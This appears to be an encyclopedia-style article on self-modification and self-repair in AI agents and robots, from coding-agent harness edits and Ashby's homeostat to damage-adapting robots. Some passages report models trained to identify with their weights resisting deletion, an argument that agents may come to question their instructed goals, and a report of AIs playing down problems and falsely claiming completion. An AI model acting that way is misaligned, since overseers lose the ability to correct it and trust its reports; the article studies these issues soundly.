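# Self-modification and self-repair in goal-directed artificial agents

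## What counts as self-repair and self-modification

Self-modification, in artificial intelligence, is any lasting change that an agent makes to the parts that produce its own behaviour. An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about a result, such as a robot crossing a warehouse or a language model working through a list of software bugs. Self-repair is self-modification meant to restore a function lost through damage or a fault. The theory goes back at least to the late 1940s, when John von Neumann worked on machines that copy and vary their own descriptions. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules, though it relied on its user to weed out the bad ones (Ren, Chen and colleagues, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Most of the practice is recent. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues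 108 methods for changing coding agents, 75 of which date from 2026.

One small example includes most of what counts as self-repair and self-modification. In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) asked the coding agent Claude Code to fix reported bugs in SymPy, an open-source mathematics library. The agent tried to run the tests with pytest, which was not installed, and only then found the project's own test runner, bin/test. The researchers then had the agent review the finished session and propose changes to its own set-up. It proposed a two-line file, to be loaded at the start of every session, that named bin/test and warned that pytest was absent. On a later SymPy bug, the agent tried pytest first in all five sessions without the file and in none of the five with it.

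The agent in this case has two main components, the weights and the harness. The weights are the learned numbers inside the neural network that determine what it outputs. The harness is the ordinary program code around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a control loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The two-line file changed the harness but not the weights. Other edits change the control loop. One harness in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) contains new code that detects when the agent submits an empty patch, returns a message that the patch contains no source-code changes, and gives the agent another turn.

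An evaluator scores the agent's work and can be a test suite, a benchmark or a human judge. An acceptance rule determines whether a proposed self-modification is kept. Zhou and colleagues write the agent at round *t* as A_t and the proposed version as Ã_{t+1}. If the rule accepts the proposal, A_{t+1} = Ã_{t+1}; otherwise the agent stays the same, so A_{t+1} = A_t. In the SymPy case, two researchers acted as the acceptance rule by choosing which proposals to put in place.

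### The parts an agent might change

| Part | What a change alters | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and stored skills | What the agent can recall or reuse in later tasks | Easy, once someone finds the faulty entry |
| Harness | Instructions, tools and the order of steps in every task | Easy where earlier versions survive |
| Weights | Dispositions across all tasks at once | Easy to restore as a whole from a saved copy; hard to remove one lesson |
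| Learning rule | How all later learning happens | The old rule can return, but what the new one taught remains |
| Physical body | What a robot can sense, reach and carry | Depends on spare parts |
| Goal or evaluator | Which results the agent pursues and which later changes look like gains | Technically easy, but the changed agent may have no reason to do it |

Recent surveys rank the first three rows in much the same way. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the harness as faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) go further in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, claiming that nobody can precisely roll back a weight change. That is too strong as stated, because an operator who has kept the old weights file can restore it exactly. But the operator cannot remove one bad lesson from a training run and keep the rest, the way one can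 delete a single line from a text file.

How easily a change can be reversed also depends partly on how edits and earlier versions are managed. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) reviews some methods that confine an edit to particular pieces of code on a separate branch of the version history, where a failed edit does not harm the working agent. An archive of earlier versions, from which new versions can branch, serves a similar purpose. But a change that is easy to undo may stay anyway. Lin and colleagues point out that a dangerous tool that proves useful tends to remain in the agent's library from one version to the next.

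Changing an agent's goal is a different kind of self-modification from changing how it pursues that goal, and *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models the two separately. In the policy model, every action has two components, a_t = (ǎ_t, π_{t+1}): an ordinary act on the world, and the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that the agent will follow at the next step. An agent leaves itself unchanged by choosing π_{t+1} = π_t. In the utility model, the agent can change its utility function, the formal statement of its goal. Whether it would do so is a question of goal preservation, its tendency to keep its present goal when it modifies itself. Two other properties matter to the people in charge of the agent. Corrigibility is accepting their correction, retraining or shutdown without resisting, and teachability is the capacity to keep learning from human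 correction after self-modification.

### Repair, reorganisation and improvement

Suppose an agent keeps a note to run SymPy's tests with bin/test, and SymPy's developers rename that file. In every session, an agent following the note will now look for a file that doesn't exist. Correcting the note is self-repair, because the agent had a working way to run the tests and lost it. A self-repairing system's reference state is the condition it treats as healthy and tries to restore. If that state is badly chosen, a repair can do harm even when it restores the state correctly.

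Reorganisation is self-modification that rearranges or replaces working parts because the present arrangement fails at the task. Zhou and colleagues describe, for example, an agent that moves its validation step ahead of a rewrite that takes a lot of work, so that it finds wrong assumptions before the rewrite begins. No part had broken, and the change adds no new ability.

Self-improvement is self-modification meant to raise performance above its earlier level. The original SymPy note is an example, because the agent had never had a reliable first step to restore. Self-improvement is recursive when it also improves the ability to make further improvements. This would happen if the agent rewrote the review procedure that produced the note and the new procedure yielded better notes. *ReSI* (2026) credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with distinguishing recursive self-improvement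 from both mere self-modification and self-improvement within a fixed algorithm. Repeated tuning is not recursive if the tuner stays the same throughout.

### Neighbouring activities

Ordinary machine learning also changes a model's weights permanently, but it differs from self-modification in who brings about the change. In ordinary training, engineers choose the data, set the schedule and run the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "locus of autonomy" for this difference. Temporary adaptation is not self-modification either, because a model that picks up a pattern from examples in its instructions reverts when the session ends.

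Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own attempts, is hard to classify. Ren and colleagues count it as an indirect form of self-improvement when the agent's own behaviour supplies the training data. Yet in their history of the field, they set aside Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which also learned from its own results, because its learning algorithm stayed fixed. These two judgements are hard to reconcile. It is more workable to say that an agent modifies itself when it decides to start a training run or picks what to train on, and that it is learning in the ordinary way when its weights change under a rule it can neither invoke nor stop.

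Making a tool is self-modification only if the tool remains available to the agent. For example, a script that renames files becomes part of the agent if it is saved to a library that the harness provides in every later session, but it is ordinary work if it is used for one project and then deleted.

Copying an agent leaves the original unchanged and adds a second one. Copying counts as a step in self-modification when the copy differs from the original and takes over its work. This happens in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that produces altered versions of its own code.

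The largest source of confusion is the use of AI models to build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude, the company's model, had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, while people still chose most of the goals. This code helps produce another model with its own weights and leaves the Claude model that wrote it unchanged. Anthropic reserves the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point.

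*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats recursion as a property of a whole research-and-development system. It uses a number, R_AI, to compare the gain that each development cycle passes on with the rate at which further research gets harder. When R_AI is above 1, gains grow from one cycle to the next. Such recursion doesn't require a program that rewrites itself, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes. AI-assisted research doesn't have to be recursive either. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes systems that make other products more efficient from a research process that works on itself. In practice, a laboratory has a natural point at which to inspect a successor before release, whereas an agent that edits its own harness in the middle of a job may offer none.

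### Where the self ends

All these classifications depend on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, illustrates this with a neural network, an optimiser that adjusts its weights, and a pipeline that decides when to run the optimiser. Training changes the system from outside if the system under study is the network alone, but it may count as self-modification if the system also includes the optimiser. Koch adds that widening the boundary changes the object of study without giving the network any new power over itself.

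Drawing the agent's boundary in the wrong place can hide a change. An inspector who compares only weights files will see no difference from month to month, even if the agent's harness has become a different program, which is why *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) recommends examining both. The boundary is also not always clear from the code. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) observes that in a simple learning program written as a single sequence of instructions, it may be unclear which lines are the agent and which are its environment.

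The "self" of an agent built on a language model should by default include the weights and the harness, with its memory and stored skills. For a robot, it should also include the body. An outside trainer or evaluator is part of the environment until the agent can alter it. By that standard, deep self-modification is still rare. Koch finds no uncontroversial case of a current artificial system revising the criterion it uses to judge its own changes.

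Training can also shape what a language model treats as itself, and so which changes it accepts. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on statements identifying "I" with the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The statements expressed no wishes, but models trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. They approved shutdown and deletion in 74% of responses when an identical deployment would continue elsewhere, but in only 18% when the substitute was an unrelated model. The models were choosing among written options, so these results may overstate or understate what they would do with real control of their files. The results still give designers a reason to decide deliberately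 what a model should treat as itself.

### Four awkward cases

An agent that finds its harness broken and restores last Tuesday's backup is repairing itself, using the backup as its reference state. If an administrator restores the same backup, the resulting files are identical, but the agent has not modified itself. Either way, restoring the backup erases everything added since Tuesday, including any corrections people made.

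A note for a later session counts if it becomes one of the parts that produce behaviour, but not if it is only stored on disk. In one of Treude and Baltes's tests, a new configuration file was present in all five sessions, but the agent never read it or ran the check it set up. Zhou and colleagues propose a measure for such cases, δ_t, which is the distance between the agent's action probabilities before and after an update. If δ_t is zero, the update made no difference to the agent's choice in that situation. A value above zero means that the agent's behaviour changed, though not necessarily for the better.

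An office agent might retrain the language model it runs on when the same model also runs the company's mail filter and customer chat. The agent has then modified itself, but it has also modified two other programs, for which it is an outside trainer. Undoing the change no longer concerns only the agent, because the people who run the chat may have come to rely on the new behaviour.

Finally, a repair may leave an agent working better than it did before the fault. For example, an agent's search tool stops working, and the agent writes a replacement that finds files twice as fast as the old one did. This is self-repair by its aim and an improvement by its result, and both descriptions can apply. The reference state for future repairs then needs to be decided, because an agent that still treats the old speed as healthy will not notice if half the gain later disappears.

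### How recent surveys draw the line

Most surveys prefer the term "self-evolving agent" and share a central criterion, that the agent's own experience leads to a persistent change in its components. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) uses almost the same criterion. The surveys differ in what else they require.

| Survey | How long the change must last | Who must drive it | Human approval of each change | Must it help? |
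|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Beyond a passing instruction | The agent, at least in part | Not ruled out | It must aim to |
| Lin and colleagues | Across sessions | The agent decides when and what | Ruled out | A feedback signal must steer it |
| Ren and colleagues | Beyond the current task | The agent's own running supplies the signal | Left open | Gain is the purpose, with no set test |
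| Zhou and colleagues | Until reuse, in the same task or a later one | The system generates the update from its coding experience | Allowed | Yes, in a fair comparison with the earlier version |

The differences affect which systems count. Gao and colleagues list AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, among their representative methods. Zhou and colleagues exclude that search because the programs it improves are the task, not the agent.

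The SymPy note fails the test of Lin and colleagues because people approved it. Gao and colleagues, who grade systems from "proto-evolution" to "strong self-evolution", would presumably place it near the weak end, because the experimenters started the review. Whether it meets the criteria of Zhou and colleagues depends on whether it helped, which is doubtful. The failed attempts to run pytest stopped, but the file's second line was an instruction to run extra code checks, and the median session grew from 88 to 156 seconds with no consistent gain in bugs fixed.

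Two of these requirements are better left out of the definition. One is that no person approves the change. Approval concerns who controls the acceptance rule, and if it disqualified a change, an agent would stop being self-modifying as soon as someone supervised it properly. The other is proven benefit, which would exclude every harmful self-modification. Treude and Baltes report a mild example of a harmful one. For Sphinx, a documentation tool, the agent wrote a list of tests already known to fail, with an instruction to blame any other failure on its own edits. The list was incomplete. On an unrelated bug, four of five sessions with the file ran extra comparisons to find out whether a failure was old, while sessions without it ran none. The median time was 245 seconds with the file and 82 seconds without it.

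## When a hard task is a reason to change oneself

In the SymPy and Sphinx cases, researchers told the agent when to review its own set-up. An agent working alone needs a rule for when to switch from its task to modifying itself. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, built a machine around one such rule in 1948 and explained the theory in *Design for a Brain* (1952).

### Ashby's two loops

Ashby wanted to explain how a purely mechanical system could come to behave better. One of his examples is a kitten that may walk almost into a fire the first time it meets one, but later settles at a distance where it is warm and safe. His explanation has two loops. In the inner loop, the animal and its surroundings act on each other while the connections inside the animal stay the same. The outer loop responds to a few essential variables, such as body temperature, which must stay within limits for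 the animal to survive. When one of them goes outside its limits, the outer loop changes the internal connections blindly, and the inner loop continues with the new connections. If these keep the variables within their limits, the outer loop makes no further changes.

Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. It needs no record of why the old arrangement failed and no description of a better one. Some bacteria do something loosely similar when they mutate faster under stress. Lecture slides by Di Paolo (2006) call the outer loop a "secondary feedback" and add that nobody has yet specified the mechanisms in real organisms.

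The homeostat, Ashby's test machine, had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on each magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at either end, and picked up a voltage that depended on the magnet's angle. The unit turned this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre and sent it to the other three units, where it ran through coils that pushed on their magnets. Each magnet's movement thus disturbed the other three. Each connection had a strength and a polarity, which determined how hard and in which direction it pushed. Depending on these settings, all four magnets either returned to the centre after a nudge or swung away faster and faster.

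For the outer loop, each unit had a uniselector, a stepping switch with 25 positions, wired with values Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The four switches gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a unit's magnet swung about 45° from the centre, its current became strong enough to close a relay, and the unit's switch advanced one position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back.

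In one trial, a single unit fed its output back into itself. The operator pushed the magnet and it returned to the centre. The operator then reversed the polarity of the connection, so the feedback that had centred the magnet now drove it outwards. When the magnet passed the limit, the switch moved once, to a setting that happened to be stable. After a second reversal, the switch went through three unstable settings and stopped at the fourth.

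Ashby acknowledged that if the builder puts the limits in the wrong place, such a machine may seek an inappropriate goal or do nothing until it is nearly too late. He compared this with a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, and whose mother several times found her leaning against a hot stove. The machine can also fail if its switch moves too soon, discarding a good setting before it has had time to work, or too late, letting damage build up. The homeostat also had no memory, so after adapting to one environment and then to another, it had to search from the beginning when the first one returned.

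### Search time

Ashby's most useful result for a designer is that the search is much shorter when the machine can keep partial successes. Suppose a machine has N parts, each with probability p of coming right on any trial. If all of them must come right on the same trial, the search takes 1/p^N trials on average. If the machine can settle one part, keep it and go on to the next, the average is N/p. With p = 1/2 and N = 20, the first method takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 trials on average and the second takes 2 × 20 = 40. A machine that retries all its unsettled parts on every trial, and keeps each one as soon as it comes right, needs only about six.

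The gap grows quickly with the number of parts. For a thousand parts and one trial a second, Ashby calculates that searching all the parts together would take about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. Searching them one at a time would take 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes, by the formula (Ashby printed 8 minutes, apparently by mistake).

The shorter search is possible only if the machine can detect which parts are right. A single pass-or-fail verdict on the whole does not show that nineteen of twenty parts are fine, so the machine is left with the million-trial search. Each part therefore needs its own test and a place to save a working version, and the parts must be separate enough that changing one does not spoil another. For a coding agent, this would mean checking the file-search tool on files with known contents, instead of judging it by whether the agent eventually fixed the bug. However, Ashby observes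 that a machine of wholly independent parts adapts fast but cannot represent a complex, well-integrated organism. Two parts of an agent can also pass their own tests and still fail together, so a test of the whole remains necessary.

He applies the same arithmetic to a machine that must find one arrangement to suit many environments. If an arrangement has a one-in-ten chance of suiting each environment, and the machine tries ten arrangements a second, finding one that suits three environments takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries. This is a reason for an agent to load different instructions for different kinds of work rather than look for one set that serves them all.

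The homeostat's changes were blind, however, and a language model that has read the error message can often do much better than an even chance. If each of twenty parts has a 90% chance of coming right on each trial, rewriting them all at once takes about eight trials on average, while fixing them one by one takes about 22. The two methods take equally long when that chance is about 85%. Below that, fixing parts one by one is faster, and its advantage grows the less the agent understands its own fault.

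### What repeated failure can mean

The homeostat rearranged itself whenever a magnet swung too far, whatever the cause. But an agent can fail for reasons that no change to the agent would fix.

| What is wrong | A check that would show it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| A broken part | The part fails on an input it used to handle | Self-repair |
| A missing skill | All parts work, but the agent also fails at easier tasks of the same kind | Training, or a new tool |
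| An impossible task | Two of the requirements contradict each other | Reporting it |
| A faulty test | The test rejects an answer known to be right | Telling whoever maintains the test |
| A badly chosen goal | Success would leave the original problem unsolved | Another subgoal, or a question to the person who set the goal |

Failures alone do little to distinguish these causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent starts by giving each of the five causes a probability of 20%. An attempt fails 90% of the time if a part is broken or a skill is missing, 95% of the time if the goal is badly chosen, and always if the task is impossible or the test is faulty. The probability of five failures in a row is then 0.9⁵ = 0.59 for a broken part or a missing skill, 0.95⁵ = 0.77 for a bad goal, and 1 for the other two. After five failures, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 15% each for the broken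 part and the missing skill, 20% for the bad goal, and 25% each for the impossible task and the faulty test.

Now the agent submits an answer to an easier task, one that a person has already confirmed to be right, and the same test scores it. Say a faulty test rejects such an answer 90% of the time and a sound test rejects it 5% of the time. If the test rejects it, the probability that the test is faulty becomes

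(0.253 × 0.9) / (0.253 × 0.9 + 0.747 × 0.05) ≈ 0.86.

If the test accepts it, the probability drops to 3%. A rejection is 18 times as likely if the test is faulty as it is if a part is broken, while one more failed attempt is only 1.11 times as likely. It would take about 27 more failures to shift the odds between those two causes as much as one rejection does. More failures can't help distinguish a faulty test from an impossible task, because both make failure certain.

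Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Live-SWE-agent* that sed, a common command for replacing text in files, returns a success code even when the text to be replaced isn't there. An agent may then believe that it has made its fix, and take the next failed test as evidence that it misunderstood the bug. Their agent wrote its own editing tool, which prints a warning when it finds nothing to replace.

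Thinking harder about the failure is a poor substitute for such a check. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) argues that reflection improves reliability only when paired with verification, because a model cannot detect subtle failures in its own answer without testing it. An agent that mistakes a faulty test for a fault in itself could do real harm by changing itself, because any change that raised its score would fit it more closely to the test's mistake.

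### Cheaper responses to failure

Trying another plan is usually the best first response, because a bad plan lasts only as long as the task. Asking a person causes a delay, but the person may know something the agent cannot find out, such as that the test is out of date or that the customer no longer wants the feature. Reporting failure is right when the task is impossible, and often when the budget has run out. It also leaves people to decide whether the goal or the evaluator should change.

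Self-modification makes most sense when the agent has found that the fault lies in itself and expects it to recur. A change that takes an hour to make and test, and saves five minutes on each later task, recovers that hour after twelve tasks. A change based on a wrong diagnosis also affects later tasks, much as the incomplete Sphinx list slowed work on an unrelated bug.

Agents do not always report their failures. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes first-hand experience of AI systems often playing down problems, stopping early and claiming to have finished, mostly on harder or larger tasks. If an agent's self-repair depends on its own reports of how the work went, this habit keeps it from starting a correction when something goes wrong, just as the girl's missing sense of pain did for her.

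### Changes made during a single task

Live-SWE-agent writes its own tools while fixing a bug. It starts as about a hundred lines of code that can only run commands in a terminal. Its instructions explain how to write a script and use it as a tool, and after every step a short message prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help. For a project that catalogues books, the agent wrote a script that displays files in MARC, a library record format, in readable form. Xia and colleagues argue that an agent could not have prepared such a tool in advance, because the need for it becomes clear only during the work.

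On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% with the basic agent, 64% when only the opening instructions mentioned writing tools, and 76% when a reminder followed every step. The model wrote a similar number of tools per problem in the last two versions (2.92 and 3.28), which suggests that the reminder helped it write more suitable tools rather than many more. The size of the gain is less certain, since each problem is worth two percentage points. On all 500 problems, the model's score rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, a much smaller improvement.

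The method also hurt a weak model, GPT-5-Nano, whose score on the 50 problems fell from 44% to 14% because it often failed to identify what the tools were for and got stuck in a loop. Agents that struggle because their model is weak may therefore be the least able to improve themselves this way.

Live-SWE-agent gets a reminder to consider making tools after easy steps as well as hard ones, so the prompt to change does not depend on difficulty. It discards the tools after each task, so making them is closer to ordinary work than to self-modification, although Xia and colleagues suggest saving the useful ones for later.

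Systems that prove theorems can retrain their weights to solve a single problem. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. For the most difficult problems, it uses test-time reinforcement learning, in which it generates millions of variants of the problem and learns from them (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). AlphaProof's general training drew on 80 million problems, while this special training uses only the target problem and its variants (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). *LADDER* (2025) applies a similar method to hard integrals, building a tree of simpler variants of the integral and training the model on it.

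*Aristotle* (2025) describes a Lean prover that attempts a problem along with many lemmas, which are smaller statements that might help to prove it. If the main problem remains unsolved, the system retrains on records of those attempts and tries again. As in Ashby's outer loop, failure triggers the change, but here experience guides it, whereas the homeostat relied on chance. Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the method solved difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same search budget, so more searching does not explain the gain, though retraining also takes computation.

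*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) extends the idea to problems where the aim is to beat the best known solution. Its method, TTT-Discover, keeps training a model on its attempts at one problem. Reinforcement learning is normally used to produce a model that does well on average, but TTT-Discover uses the model only to find one excellent solution. With an open model, it set new records on almost all the problems its developers tried. It also did significantly better than ThetaEvolve, a rival method, with the same model and computing budget.

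These systems can diagnose their failures more easily than most agents can. When a program checks the proof, the test is unlikely to be faulty, so the main question is whether the system lacks a skill or the problem has no solution. Retraining may supply the skill, and if the problem has no solution, the loss is mostly computing time. Operators can also keep the general weights and discard the specialised ones, so a system need not lose its old abilities as the homeostat did. An office agent with a vague assignment and an unreliable test has neither advantage.

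### Whether difficulty leads an agent to question its goals

The homeostat could change its connections but not its limits, which Ashby had fixed by setting the relays to close at about 45°. A language-model agent, by contrast, can reason about its goals as easily as about its methods. Lucassen (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, argues that the skill an agent needs to get unstuck may lead it from questioning its methods to questioning its goals.

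Lucassen calls this skill stepping back. An agent steps back when it drops an approach that no longer looks promising and returns to the goal behind it. For example, an agent might be proving a lemma to prove a theorem, which it needs to finish a project and do what its users asked. It can spend its whole budget on a hopeless lemma if it never steps back, but it gets nowhere with any approach if it steps back all the time. An agent that is good at long tasks will therefore probably have learned when to step back.

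Lucassen then claims that this skill will generalise widely, because the same move is useful at every level and in every kind of work. The most efficient version would be to step back exactly when doing so would change what the agent does next. But nothing in this rule exempts the goal of doing what the users asked. Suppose an agent follows instructions only because it has never examined whether it should. Examining the question would change its behaviour, so under the rule it should do so. Lucassen expects the result to be bad for many agents, because their values are a collection of rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. An agent that tried to make them consistent might adopt some simpler principle that its developers never intended.

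A commenter on *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* brought task difficulty into the argument. Lucassen had offered people as a counterexample, since capable people often go for years without questioning their larger plans. The commenter replied that people usually step back after a failure, and that most life plans are easy enough to fail rarely. Hard research fails often and completely, so an AI system doing it would have to reconsider its higher goals much more often. Lucassen was about to answer that total failure in research had never raised doubts about whether to do the research at all, but realised that it had, and accepted the point.

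The Bayesian example gives this reply some support, but only once the agent has properly diagnosed its failures. After five failures, the probability that the goal was badly chosen was still about 20%. If the agent then ruled out a broken part, a missing skill and a faulty test, that probability would rise to 44%. An agent is therefore reasoning badly if it questions its goal after every setback, but if it has eliminated the other explanations, it may be right that the goal is at fault, and that goal may be the one a person gave it.

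Lucassen notes that the larger argument needs all four of its steps to hold: long tasks require stepping back, the skill generalises, it reaches the agent's values, and examining those values makes the agent worse. If each step independently had an 80% chance of being true, the argument would have a 41% chance. Lucassen also distrusts predictions about AI that are based on how people think, but admits in a footnote that ten minutes of searching turned up no concrete example of such a prediction failing. The commenter accepted the first three steps but found the last one weak, and thought that goals learned imperfectly in training were more likely to cause trouble than conflicts between values. The argument also assumes that the agent follows instructions as a means to some further goal. If following instructions is one of its basic goals, the agent can step back from a failed method without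 questioning that goal.

Experiments could settle some of this. Lucassen suggests copying an agent mid-task and making one copy stop to reconsider its priorities. If that copy changes course, the original should have reconsidered sooner. In a later paper with the same title, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) began to develop tests for this kind of reconsideration and for unstable preferences, though they said such problems were not obviously present in language models at the time.

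Lucassen also proposed limiting how readily an agent reconsiders its larger plans. Developers would train it to notice recent, low-level mistakes quickly, leave it slow to notice mistakes in its larger plans, and restart it when it got stuck. The commenter objected that such an agent could solve only moderately hard problems, because being unable to notice past mistakes is a serious handicap. Developers could address this objection by letting the agent notice that a high-level goal may be wrong, but requiring it to refer the matter to a person instead of choosing a new goal itself. This would cause some delay on hard problems and depend on the agent reporting its failures honestly.

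## Self-repair in robots and software

Once an agent has concluded that a failure comes from a fault in itself, repair takes five steps: detecting the fault, locating it, choosing a remedy, applying it and checking the result. Suppose a warehouse robot starts drifting to the left. To detect the drift, it must compare its measured path with a record of the intended one. To locate the fault, it needs a test that distinguishes between possible causes, since a worn wheel and a weak motor can produce the same drift. The remedy could be a spare wheel, or a steering rule that compensates for the worn one. Some part of the robot must keep working during the repair to apply the remedy. The robot should then repeat the run that went wrong and a few that used to go right, because a steering correction that suits an empty robot may throw a loaded one off course.

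### Robots that work around damage

Engineers have usually given robots sensors to diagnose expected faults and a prepared plan for each one. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robots that can adapt like animals* that this approach fails whenever the diagnosis is wrong or there is no plan for the damage.

In 2006, researchers at Cornell University tested a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and it started with no information about how its parts fitted together. The robot made an arbitrary movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 candidate models of itself that might explain the reading. It then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, because the result would best show which models were wrong. After 16 movements, it used the most accurate model to work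 out a way of walking in simulation, then used that gait on its real body.

The robot found the correct arrangement of its parts in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 of 30 for two versions that chose their movements at random. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg, leaving 9.7 cm. The robot's estimate of that length was off by 2.2 cm on average, while the random versions were off by 4.6 and 5.6 cm. With the corrected model, the robot devised a new gait and kept moving forward. Earlier robots that recovered by physical trial and error needed hundreds or thousands of trials.

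Even so, the robot modelled its own undamaged body incorrectly in more than half of the runs. It could not detect these errors directly, though disagreement among its candidate models was a rough warning sign (its correlation with the true error was 0.43). After the damage, the search could change only the sizes of the limbs, not how they connected, so a leg that had come loose and jammed against its neighbour would have been misdiagnosed however many movements the robot tried.

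Cully and colleagues left out the diagnosis. Their robot had six legs and 18 motors, and before any damage occurred, a computer prepared a map of different gaits for it. The map sorted gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, with five possible values per leg, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A search through 40 million simulated gaits filled about 13,000 of these cells, each with the fastest gait found for it. The search took about two weeks on one computer, but it has to be run only once for each robot design.

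When the robot notices that it has slowed down, it tries the most promising gait on the map, measures its speed and corrects the map. The correction also affects similar gaits. If P(x) is the speed the map gives for gait x, the prediction after t trials is

μ_t(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(P_{1:t} − P(χ_{1:t})),

where the bracket holds the differences between the measured speeds and the speeds on the map for the gaits tried so far, and k and K express how similar the gaits are to one another. With one trial and no measurement noise, the correction is the shortfall multiplied by the similarity. Say the map gives 0.30 m/s for a gait and the damaged robot manages only 0.05, a shortfall of 0.25. A gait with a similarity of 0.8 and a predicted speed of 0.32 drops to 0.12. One with a similarity of 0.1 and a predicted speed of 0.28 drops only to about 0.26, so the robot will probably try that kind next. One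 bad trial can thus rule out a whole family of gaits that depend on the missing leg.

The search stops when a gait reaches 90% of the highest speed the map still predicts for any gait. Across four kinds of damage, the search took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds.

| Condition | Standard hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found by the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
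| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

This is probably the better method for getting a robot home from a disaster site, because the robot needs to walk but does not need an explanation of what is wrong. However, the method does not identify the part a mechanic would need to bring. It also works only if the map contains a gait that the damaged robot can still use, and designers have to choose in advance how the map sorts behaviours.

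### Robots that replace their parts

The broken leg stayed broken in both of these experiments, whereas Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) worked on the body itself in *Robot metabolism*. They use "robot metabolism" for a process in which a robot grows by taking in parts from its surroundings or from other robots. The robot may receive only energy and parts of the kinds it already has, and only robots made of the same parts may help it.

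The Truss Link, a building block for robots, is a bar that stretches from 28 to 43 cm and has a magnetic connector at each end. According to Columbia Engineering, it is modeled on the Geomag toy. Six links can form a tetrahedron that crawls by shifting its edges. If the tetrahedron picks up a seventh link and uses it as a walking stick, it moves 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope.

In the repair experiment, the walking stick was meant to run out of power. When a link's battery runs low, its program contracts it fully and withdraws its magnets, and it drops off. The robot first attached itself to a replacement nearby. The dead link then detached and rolled down the slope, and the tetrahedron toppled twice to get into position. It had picked up the new link after just over three minutes and was walking with it after just over six.

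However, a person at a keyboard controlled the links in all the physical experiments, choosing commands or starting prepared sequences of movements. Except for the rule about low batteries, the operator detected and located faults, chose remedies and checked the results, so the robot demonstrated only that it could apply a remedy. In another test, Wyder and colleagues let robots crawl off a 30 cm ledge and then tried to reassemble them. Some recovered their shape, but in several attempts the links rolled away and made recovery impossible. Random commands could not replace the operator, since they never produced a tetrahedron in 2,000 simulated runs of 20 minutes each.

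Some soft robots don't need to find spare parts because their material closes its own cuts. The review *Toward Autonomous Self-Healing in Soft Robotics* notes that components added to aid healing make a robot larger and heavier and increase its energy use, a serious problem for a robot that carries its own power. Materials that heal without a trigger, or are triggered by water, sunlight or air, would use less energy.

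### Software that manages itself

Software has an advantage over robots because a spare copy costs almost nothing. In 2001, IBM proposed computer systems that would manage themselves. It called the idea autonomic computing, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes how such systems might work. Each component, such as a database or a printer, has a manager program that repeatedly monitors it, analyses the readings, plans a response and executes it. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge.

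One example is an accounting system that installs an upgrade with five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output from three of them, and the system immediately goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program then analyzes the log files and the dependencies between modules, and infers that one of the three caused the faults in all of them. It sends a report to a human developer, who fixes the module for a later upgrade. Having the old version at hand lets the system restore service before looking for the cause, an option that a robot that has lost a leg rarely has.

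Kephart and Chess expected their goal to take many years to reach. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, built something close to it for a language-model agent. MOSS can rewrite the harness code of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through channels such as Slack. Cai and colleagues argue that changing instructions, skills or memory cannot fix some faults, such as code that sends a message to the wrong place.

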